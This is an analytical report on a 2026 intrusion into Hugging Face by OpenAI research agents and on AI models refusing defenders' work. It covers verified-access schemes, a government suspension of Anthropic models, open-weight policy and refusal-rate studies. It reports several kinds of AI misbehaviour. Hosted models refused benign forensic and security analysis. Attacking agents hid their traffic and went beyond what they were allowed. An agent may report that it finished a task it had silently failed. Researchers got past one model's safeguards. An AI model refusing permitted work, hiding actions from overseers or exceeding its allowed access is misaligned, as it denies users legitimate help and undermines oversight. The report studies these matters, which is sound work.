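Hugging Face said in its disclosure that using hosted models "did not work". Its other description of the refusals, "a large part", is weaker and implies that the models did some of what the analysts asked. A team might still abandon models that refuse only some requests, because a reconstruction with unpredictable gaps is hard to rely on, and working out which requests will pass takes time.

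The only account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face. OpenAI and METR studied the attacking agents, not the defenders' conversations with Claude. But other security workers describe similar trouble. Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media about having "hit the same wall" and staying with an older model, Opus 4.6, because the guardrails on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. This supports Hugging Face's account, although Krell's solution was an older closed model.

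### What GLM 5.2 produced

The analysts switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had released in mid-June. They ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, using a compressed version from NVIDIA that needs less memory. Hugging Face wrote that it had not anticipated being limited in its choice of models.

The model worked inside agents that went through the log of the intruder's actions. Their work had four results:

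- a timeline of the intrusion
- a list of traces, such as addresses and files, that would reveal the same intruder elsewhere
- a map of the credentials the intruder had touched
- a separation of real damage from decoy activity

The agents had split, encrypted and compressed much of their traffic, so a person reading the logs would have seen mostly gibberish. GLM 5.2 helped the analysts work out the scheme, decode most of the hidden material and build a tool for browsing the results. In the final reconstruction, the analysts sorted the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups.

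A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the analysts recovered after decoding the traffic, according to noze. A team that stopped at the simple search could have left working credentials in an intruder's hands, although Hugging Face also replaced other secrets as a precaution, which might have disabled some of those credentials anyway.

Hugging Face said that this approach took hours instead of the usual days. The comparison is an estimate, because no human team did the same work in parallel, but it is credible. At one minute per action, a single analyst would need nearly 300 hours to read the log once. The public dates are also consistent with the claim. The disclosure, which describes the finished reconstruction, came out three days after the intruder's last action, and those three days included the failed attempt with hosted models.

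The fuller timeline took another eleven days, and OpenAI contributed to it, so GLM 5.2 did not produce it alone. OpenAI's August report agrees with the timeline on the main steps of the intrusion. This is good evidence that the published sequence is right, but because the two companies had worked together, it is not an independent test of what GLM 5.2 found in its first few hours.

The first reconstruction also did not reveal who had attacked Hugging Face. On 16 July the company still did not know which model had powered the agents. When OpenAI contacted it four days later, Hugging Face reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies made the connection by comparing stolen credentials and other traces.

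Hugging Face also valued the privacy of a local model. The attack data, including the credentials in it, stayed in the company's environment during the analysis. Cancelled credentials are harmless to share, but analysts often don't know which credentials an intruder has taken until they have finished reading the logs. Sending all the data to an outside service before then would expose it a second time, including any credentials that still work.

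### Whether the model helped to contain the intrusion

Sundaram wrote that the defenders turned to an open-weight model to contain the threat, and NVIDIA wrote that the model helped to analyse and contain the intrusion. Journalists made similar claims. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) appeared the day after OpenAI's announcement. The headline of *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) also credited GLM 5.2 with containment. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had used the model to detect the attack as well as to understand its scope.

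The order of events is largely clear from where the logs were found. They were on the outside server that the agents had used as a base. In the passage that Schneier reproduced, Hugging Face said that it had retrieved them "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". Its analysts therefore could not have given the logs to Claude, GLM 5.2 or any other model until the team was already shutting the intruder out. EconoTimes also placed GLM 5.2's work after containment. The analysis may have overlapped with the last part of the shutdown, since none of these accounts gives its starting time.

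OpenAI (2026) left this order unclear in its announcement of 21 July. It wrote that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models" when the two teams connected, which could mean that Hugging Face used the models for both tasks or only for the reconstruction. But OpenAI's earliest contact with Hugging Face came four days after the intruder's last action, so any containment still under way was cleanup.

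That cleanup is the best support for the alliance's wording. Cancelling stolen keys is part of containment, and the analysis showed which keys the intruder had touched. If Hugging Face used the analysis to cancel credentials that still worked, GLM 5.2 helped prevent the intruder's return, and NVIDIA's phrase "analyse and contain" is defensible. Sundaram's version is much less accurate because it omits the forensic analysis, which was the model's main task.

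| Claim about GLM 5.2 | Who made it | What the companies' accounts support |
|---|---|---|
| It detected the attack | Forlini | Hugging Face credited its alert-sorting system and did not name the model in it |
| The defenders used it to contain the attack | Sundaram, and the headlines on Shen's and Udinmwen's articles | The team cut off the intruder by ordinary means, and the model's work on the logs came later or at most overlapped |
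| It helped to analyse and contain the attack | NVIDIA | It did much of the analysis, and may have helped by identifying stolen credentials |
| Defenders fixed the problem only because they had open models | The Linux Foundation | Engineers closed the flaws and rebuilt the machines, and Hugging Face credited the model with saving time in the analysis |

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) accurately described the sequence on 20 July, reporting that AI had helped detect the intrusion and later reconstruct it. The order of events was therefore public a week before the alliance launched.

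The difference matters for Sundaram's argument about permission, which concerned a team with only seconds to act. At Hugging Face, the team had already started to shut the intruder out when the refusals delayed its investigation, and it had time to find another tool.

### Verified access and the labs' responses

After the incident, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, its verified-access scheme for security work. OpenAI announced this on 21 July and mentioned it again a week later, but did not say either time whether Hugging Face had applied before the intrusion. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face did not mention any application or say whether it had asked Anthropic, whose models had refused the work, for looser safeguards.

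The incident's implications depend on whether Hugging Face had applied. If it hadn't, it met safeguards meant for the general public, and applying before the intrusion might have prevented the refusals. If it was still waiting for a decision or a provider had turned it down, the argument for keeping a local model would be much stronger. Its surprise at the refusals suggests, but does not establish, that it had made no special arrangement for this kind of work. Membership of OpenAI's scheme would not have lifted the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

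Anthropic appears not to have commented publicly on the refusals. Its June statement, a general description of its safeguards, remains the closest thing to an explanation. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned.

OpenAI's response dealt mostly with its own failures. It shut down the research model that had driven most of the attack, locked away its weights and tightened the controls on its test systems, accepting that this would slow its research. It also encouraged other defenders to apply for trusted access to its models for prevention, detection and incident response.

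OpenAI's conduct gives mixed support to a common argument against open weights, that the owner of a closed model can intervene when someone misuses it. OpenAI did intervene, and by 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of models. But it was running these agents itself, and it did not connect them with the intrusion until a week after they had stopped. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity from the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

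### How far one case goes

The intrusion shows that leading closed models can be unusable for a large part of an investigation, even for a well-known company with a legitimate purpose, and that an open-weight model can do that work at short notice. This is enough to support the mildest of the alliance's conclusions, that a security team should keep a local model as a fallback.

Hugging Face itself advised defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", to avoid refusals and keep sensitive data in-house. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further. He told Forlini that open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission", a phrase close to the one Sundaram used later that month. He also said that open source was the fastest way to give every defender the capabilities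 attackers have.

Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had already spoken out against restricting them. His general claims about what defenders need therefore deserve less weight than the company's specific account of its log analysis. His interest in the issue is no reason to doubt that the refusals happened, especially as Anthropic had said it would block some harmless requests.

Few organisations are as well placed as Hugging Face to run a large open model during an incident. Its staff work with open models every day, and it already had the hardware. A hospital or town council whose closed model refused to read its logs could not expect to set up GLM 5.2 in the middle of an incident, and would probably call in outside forensic specialists, as Hugging Face also did.

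The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models inside OpenAI, which had turned the usual safeguards down or off to measure what the models could do. A research model that nobody outside OpenAI could use carried out most of the intrusion. In its disclosure, Hugging Face had supposed that the agents ran either on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model.

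The case therefore provides little evidence about the tools available to criminals, although the alliance members' argument depends on attackers already having comparable ones. It supports NVIDIA's warning that keeping weights private does not remove the danger. It also gives some support to safeguards on hosted models. After the incident, OpenAI checked the protections it uses in its public products and found that they would have flagged the agents' high-risk actions during the test as unsafe. Safeguards of the same general kind that frustrated the defenders might have exposed the attackers if OpenAI had switched them on, though this rests on OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

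The intrusion also complicates the Linux Foundation's claim that defenders need models equal to the attackers'. GLM 5.2, an open model, was reportedly on a par with GPT-5.5, a predecessor of the GPT-5.6 Sol model that took part in the attack, and OpenAI described the research model as highly capable. GLM 5.2 was still good enough for the log analysis, but a defender trying to find unknown flaws before an attacker does might need a much stronger model.

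Others have used the incident to argue for different policies. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. That would help defenders who use closed models without any new open release, but it would also loosen the limits for attackers. OpenAI's remedy was verified access, which aims to loosen them only for defenders. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the intrusion when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* said the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. This would have little effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

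## Permission in practice: access granted and withdrawn

Sundaram's phrase "permission to act" describes a real arrangement. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted their strongest security models to organisations they had vetted, and each now has a scheme that lets security teams apply for looser safeguards. If these schemes work well, most defenders need open weights less. But a provider can withdraw access, and in June the US government showed that it could force a provider to do so.

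### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it was not ready to release generally because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The eleven launch partners included NVIDIA, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. These five were all in the Open Secure AI Alliance three months later. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

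By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and patching flaws now took longer than finding them.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to join Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were chosen because a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) added that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reportedly received access too.

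Demand far exceeded the number of places. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In its June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of that number. A town council or regional hospital had no realistic chance of joining, however legitimate its work.

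### Schemes that security teams can apply to

Most teams have to rely on verified access instead, which requires them to prove who they are, describe their work and accept certain security rules. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, the suite that now includes its trusted-access scheme. It shows the terms as they stood at the end of November and the start of December 2026.

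| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations for the lowest tier, organisations only for the two above it | Individuals and organisations for the Blue tier, organisations only for Red | Google Cloud customers, with priority for governments and essential services |
| Stated time to a decision | Two days for the lowest tier, two weeks or more for the middle one, no target for the highest | None | None |
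| What a responder gets | Fewer blocks on incident response and malware analysis, on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models | Fewer refusals on the same tasks, but in the Blue tier mostly not on the newest models | A specialised Gemini model, which partners may use for malware analysis and reverse engineering |
| Who is left out | Users on the free plan, and some organisations because of their customers or legal environment | Anyone under 18, and companies that want to pass the access on to customers | Organisations outside the priority groups, and any that fail a background check |
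| Main change after July | One level of access became three, and Mythos models were added | Two tiers and a new specialised model | Google launched the scheme in September |

Anthropic's scheme was much narrower in July, when Hugging Face needed help. It offered verified users looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models but not on Fable. Applying would not have helped Hugging Face with Fable, one of the two models that refused to process its logs, though it might have helped with Opus.

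The current version explicitly covers that kind of work. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, is for security operations, incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities. The two tiers above it are for people who attack systems with the owner's consent, such as penetration testers. In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer applicants within seven business days, and by December it aimed to answer Defense Access applicants within two. Some applicants were approved faster even before that change. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, and thought the deciding factor was having published work under their own name.

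OpenAI reorganised its scheme on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, then its general model, and Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

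OpenAI measured how often each option would carry out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with all its safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access: 95.0%

Removing the filters barely changed the result because the model itself was still trained to refuse. The test covered offensive requests, so it does not show that Blue refuses to tell an analyst what a script does. But verified access can mean anything from a slightly more lenient service to a model that will do almost everything, and a team needs to know how much its own access allows.

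Google came last. In July it had a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, but TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that the company had published no criteria for who could use it. On 2 September Google opened Fairwind with a newer model and more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google Cloud customers outside Fairwind can use the same bug-fixing agent, CodeMender, with public models. Fairwind is mainly for finding and patching flaws, although a partner's incident response team may use it.

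### The best case for verified access

A provider that has checked a passport or a business registration has much better evidence of who is asking than a filter that processes only text. Verified access therefore addresses the cause of the refusals at Hugging Face without giving the same help to everyone else.

It also addresses much of Sundaram's complaint about time. A team can apply in advance and already have permission when an attack comes. The team doesn't need expensive hardware or staff who know how to run a large model, and it gets access to some of the most capable models available. The provider can still suspend anyone who misuses them.

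An attacker might still lie on the form or steal an approved account, so Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and short-lived access keys, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual members from 1 September. OpenAI concedes its checks will not prevent all misuse. They only have to make misuse harder than it would be with a model anyone can download.

Providers can also give defenders the results of a powerful model without letting them prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described this approach on 21 August. A business customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put the model inside products that hospitals and utilities already use. OpenAI's *Putting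 frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a similar plan for the company's own partners. For a small organisation with no security staff, this approach is probably more useful than either an open model or a place in a verified-access scheme.

Some Alliance members have also pursued these options. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* listed CrowdStrike and Akamai among Daybreak's partners in May.

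### Where verified access falls short

The schemes work best for a team that has set up its access before an intrusion. Even a two-day background check is slow once an attack has begun. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were on its production servers for only about two days in all. After approval, an administrator on most business accounts must still switch the access on for the right people. Under OpenAI's scheme, it is off by default. A team that has never tested its access might not discover this until an intrusion is under way.

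Many organisations call in outside specialists after an attack, but these specialists face an extra step in getting access. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only work on a company's own systems. A firm that investigates intrusions for clients needs separate permission, which takes about another week. OpenAI also limits normal approval to internal use and sends companies with outside customers to a partner programme.

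Some defenders may never qualify for access. Anthropic wrote in October that it considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are understandable, but they could exclude a police unit investigating ransomware. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government, which an electricity company outside the US might not welcome.

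Verified users do not always get the best model either. By the end of November, Blue members had fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards for organisations without Red access. OpenAI also plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so teams that have built tools around it will have to switch to another model. Both companies warn that approved users will still get some refusals.

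Anthropic also requires members without an existing exemption to let it retain the data they send, so that it can look for misuse. A company that wants to keep stolen credentials on its own network cannot use the scheme in its normal form. Anthropic is preparing a version in which customers store the data in cloud systems they control, but had not made it generally available by early December.

Finally, the provider can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A security team's normal work looks much like such activity, so a provider could suspend a team by mistake, although none of the three companies has reported such a case.

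### The order of 12 June

The most serious withdrawal so far resulted from a US government order, not from anything a customer had done. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday and barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

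Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned officials about the problem himself. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

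Anthropic considered this a minor finding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests of the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work.

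Passing Anthropic's verification checks did not protect Glasswing partners, who lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test defenses, and that the halt would cut this work short. She also pointed out that security teams employ many non-US citizens. Even if Anthropic had been able to enforce the order as written, the order would have split those teams.

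The harm was limited because Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed online. A team that lost Fable on Friday night could have switched to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and in June this would have been an adequate fallback for most purposes. A second closed model would not help if a government restricted several providers at once, and Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases.

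### The security leaders' letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a protest letter that he and other security leaders sent on Sunday 14 June to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It asked them to reverse the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, 76 by Monday morning and nearly 150 later in the week. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* named signatories including Moussouris, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie, the chief executive of the security company Sophos and an NVIDIA security researcher.

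The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Stamos told Axios that the dispute was over the ability to write a proof of concept, a short piece of code showing that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on one, but defenders use it to decide what to fix and to check that a patch works. He said that Fable could not search the whole Linux kernel for security bugs on request, and that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete automated attack.

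The signatories' letter says that Fable was among the best models available but not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models could do what had alarmed the government. If so, defenders lost little on that particular task, which is awkward for the signatories' case. The order may still have been pointless, as they argued, because it also took little away from attackers. Their complaint about the precedent was stronger. Stamos told Axios that the government had implied American models "can't do defensive security research", and other experts feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid similar treatment.

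The letter supports the alliance members' worry about dependence. Experienced defenders lost a tool overnight because of a dispute they had no part in, and they could do little except write to the government. But they were asking for a closed model back. If open models had met all their needs, they would have had much less reason to protest.

The letter says that many signatories also use "other foundation and open-source models" every day for security audits and simulated attacks. Cybersecurity Dive added that a recent government competition had produced open-source AI systems that find vulnerabilities, often at a much lower cost than the best-known commercial models. These defenders evidently found open models useful but still thought that losing the best closed model harmed them. That supports the position of the more cautious alliance members, who want both open and closed models, rather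 than Sundaram's. But the letter concerns finding flaws in advance, where the most capable model has the greatest advantage, and says little about which model a team needs for reading logs after a break-in.

### How access returned

Anthropic restored the models in stages. On 26 June the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

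For the return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon had found more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request to Fable, the service passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release
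- to tell them quickly about serious ways around the safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for all leading developers

The new filter may have contributed to the refusals at Hugging Face two weeks later, but Fable's filters had been strict from the start and might have caused them without it. Either way, a government intervention over attackers' access left defenders with a stricter model than before. Sundaram's post mentions only the platform's permission, but by July the platform was operating partly under terms it had agreed with the government.

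Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Its June statement said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process might give defenders more warning, but their access would still depend on the government's decision.

### Open models also depend on other people's decisions

A model on a team's own servers would have kept working throughout. Zhipu released its GLM 5.2 model on 13 June, the day after Fable went offline, and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Zhipu's shares rose 33%.

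But the American government could restrict Chinese models too. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems, Axios reported signs that the Trump administration might in effect ban the most advanced Chinese open-weight models. theCUBE Research's *When Your Own Model Won't Defend You* summarises the options under discussion. Officials could issue security warnings, write new supply-chain rules or add developers to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with foreign organisations. The president could also make American companies that host such models liable for any breach. Judging by the headline on Udinmwen's article, the administration was still considering a ban in early August.

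Under these measures, a company that rents a Chinese model from an American cloud provider could lose it almost as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable, because the provider would not want the liability. A company with its own copy would keep the file. theCUBE Research therefore advises defenders to download and test models before any restriction arrives, though its author sells help with such projects and so has a commercial interest in the advice. A government could still forbid the use of downloaded models, or make the legal risk too great for a bank or hospital to accept.

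The open letter of 24 July was a response to this threat. Twenty-five companies signed it that Friday, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the weekend. Anthropic was then the only leading American developer that had not signed, and David Sacks accused it of trying to "kneecap open source". Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to sign, because the White House had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions.

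The Next Web argued that Anthropic had made the letter's case itself in June, when it said that restricting one model was pointless if others could do the same things. Supporters of open weights make the same argument about Chinese models. The comparison is partly fair, because banning one source of a widespread capability mainly affects people who follow the rules. But Anthropic was asking to keep selling a model that it could still change, as it did by adding a filter before Fable came back online on 1 July. Moonshot cannot change copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. Amodei's reply to the letter, which calls for testing before release, relies on the same difference.

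The supply of open-weight models could also be interrupted without a ban. Many of the most capable ones come from China, so a defender who wants a better model next year depends on a few Chinese companies being able to train it and willing to publish it. Any of these companies could keep its next model closed. They also need computing power, much of which has come from data centres outside China, where they can use NVIDIA chips without importing them.

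A US rule that took effect on 19 November now restricts that arrangement by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The sources' interests are unknown, and their forecast describes the worst case. Licences or other sources of chips could shorten the delay.

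The rule covers chips, so it does not stop anyone from running a Chinese model that is already public. Its effect on defenders would be gradual. Anthropic's customers lost Fable in an evening, whereas a team with GLM 5.2 or K3 on its servers would keep its model but get replacements less often, while closed models and attackers' tools kept improving. The delay would matter more for finding flaws before an attacker does than for reading logs.

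More restrictions may follow. On 3 December Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). American open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron would make defenders less dependent on Chinese developers if the models are good enough for the work and their developers keep publishing them.

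## Experiments on how often models refuse defenders

Hugging Face's trouble with Claude shows that models sometimes refuse defenders, but not how often. To measure the rate, researchers need many requests they know are legitimate. A team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, took such requests from a student competition and published its results in March 2026. The models it studied were already old by then. Tests of newer models exist, but most are small or come from the companies that sell the models.

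### The Scale AI study

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers sanction the exercise, so the students had permission to do the work they asked about. Each conversation consisted of one request and one answer. The answers came from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

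The researchers used software to search each answer for typical refusal phrases, such as "I can't help", references to company policy or warnings about misuse. They counted an answer as a refusal if it had at least one match. They meant the count to include outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and vague answers that avoided useful detail.

| Requests | Share refused |
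|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But predictions of refusal based only on attack vocabulary and claims of permission were little better than chance, while predictions based on the meaning of the whole request were much more accurate. It seems that the models refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, as a defender's questions about an attack often do.

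Surprisingly, models refused students more often when they mentioned their authorisation, for example by saying that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders). The refusal rate was 21.8% for these students, against 11.6% for everyone else. People may be more likely to mention permission when they ask for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues also had a model rewrite these requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attacks, because attackers often claim permission when trying to get past safeguards.

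This evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests. The published rates imply that only about 135 of the 2,390 requests mentioned authorisation. The paper's highest rate, 50%, is for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, a group that must have contained only about ten requests. The researchers also do not describe resending the original requests unchanged as a control. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so chance could explain part of the fall after rewriting.

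### How far to trust the rates

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. If the software overcounted refusals by the same proportion across the full set, the true overall rate would be about 8.5% instead of 12.2%. This correction is rough because the checked answers contained a much higher share of apparent refusals than the full set. The researchers call their rates upper bounds.

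The errors probably affected some tasks more than others. If a student asked what a script did, and the model explained it fully but called it "potentially malicious", the software would have counted the answer as a refusal because that phrase was one of its search terms. Answers about malware and hardening are especially likely to contain such language. This may explain much of the very high refusal rate for hardening, which mostly involves changing settings.

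The figure of zero for log analysis covers only the plainest log questions, not questions about logs like Hugging Face's. The software put each request in the first category it matched, and log analysis came last in the order. A question about logs that also mentioned malware, a breach or a password would have gone into another category.

Some requests were also not clearly defensive. In one example from the paper, a student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train competitors. The student may well have had permission, but a provider could reasonably refuse to write such a tool for a stranger.

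Llama, the open-weight model, refused least, which fits the alliance's argument, but it still refused some requests. The gap in refusal rates between the two closed models was more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Llama, so the choice of developer apparently mattered more than whether the weights were public. It is also unclear from the paper whether all three models answered the same requests.

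The study also does not show how the refusals affected the teams' performance. The researchers describe a method for comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result.

All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since changed both the models and their filters, so the rates best reflect how models behaved then.

### What refusals mean for a long task

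An agent that investigates an intrusion sends its model many requests in a row, so even a modest refusal rate can make at least one refusal likely. If a task takes ten requests, assume each is equally likely to be refused, regardless of what happened to the others. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate of 19.5%, each request has an 80.5% chance of being answered, so the chance that all ten are answered is 0.805¹⁰, or about 11%. At Llama's rate of 6.6%, it is 0.934¹⁰, or about 51%.

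In practice, refusals cluster among similar requests rather than occurring independently. For each request in their data, Campbell and colleagues examined the ten others closest in meaning. Models had refused 32.7% of these neighbours when they had refused the original request, compared with 12.3% when they had answered it. The steps of a single investigation tend to resemble one another, so some tasks will have many refusals and others none.

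In the extreme case, where a model refuses either every step of a task or none, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would complete 80.5% of tasks without a refusal and Llama 93.4%. The true figures probably lie between these and the results of the simple calculation. Because refusals cluster, more than 11% of tasks avoid them entirely, but a team that meets one refusal should expect more on the same task, and small changes of wording may not help.

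The calculation also counts any refusal as the end of the task. A person can often rephrase the question or do the refused step by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent would instead fail silently and might report that it had finished. A harness can reduce this risk by detecting the refusal and sending the request to another model. Cisco Talos, the security research group of an alliance member, recommends this arrangement, with a less restricted model that the team controls as the fallback.

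### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer models refuse benign tasks much less often, according to developers' own figures. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* compares five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on the company's private set of hacking tasks, with each developer's standard safeguards switched on. None refused more than 1.1% of the tasks that SpaceXAI considered benign, but they complied with only 6.9% to 35.7% of those it considered harmful or dual-use. Much security work is dual-use, so a team could have almost none of its requests refused, or most of them, depending on how the provider classifies those requests.

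Anthropic has published its own classification for Fable 5:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and exploit development, which they should also block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models can find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks "a large fraction".
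- Benign uses, which include log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. The filters are not meant to block these, but sometimes do.

By this standard, the analysis at Hugging Face was benign. But the logs included traces of the attackers' control channels, and building such channels is a prohibited use. A filter that classifies the request together with the attached logs could easily misclassify the analysis as an attempt to build one.

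Fixing a known flaw is also on the benign list. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), posted on 19 November, a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for easy security improvements to their own product. The agent found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. This is one anecdote, but it shows the problem persisted in late 2026.

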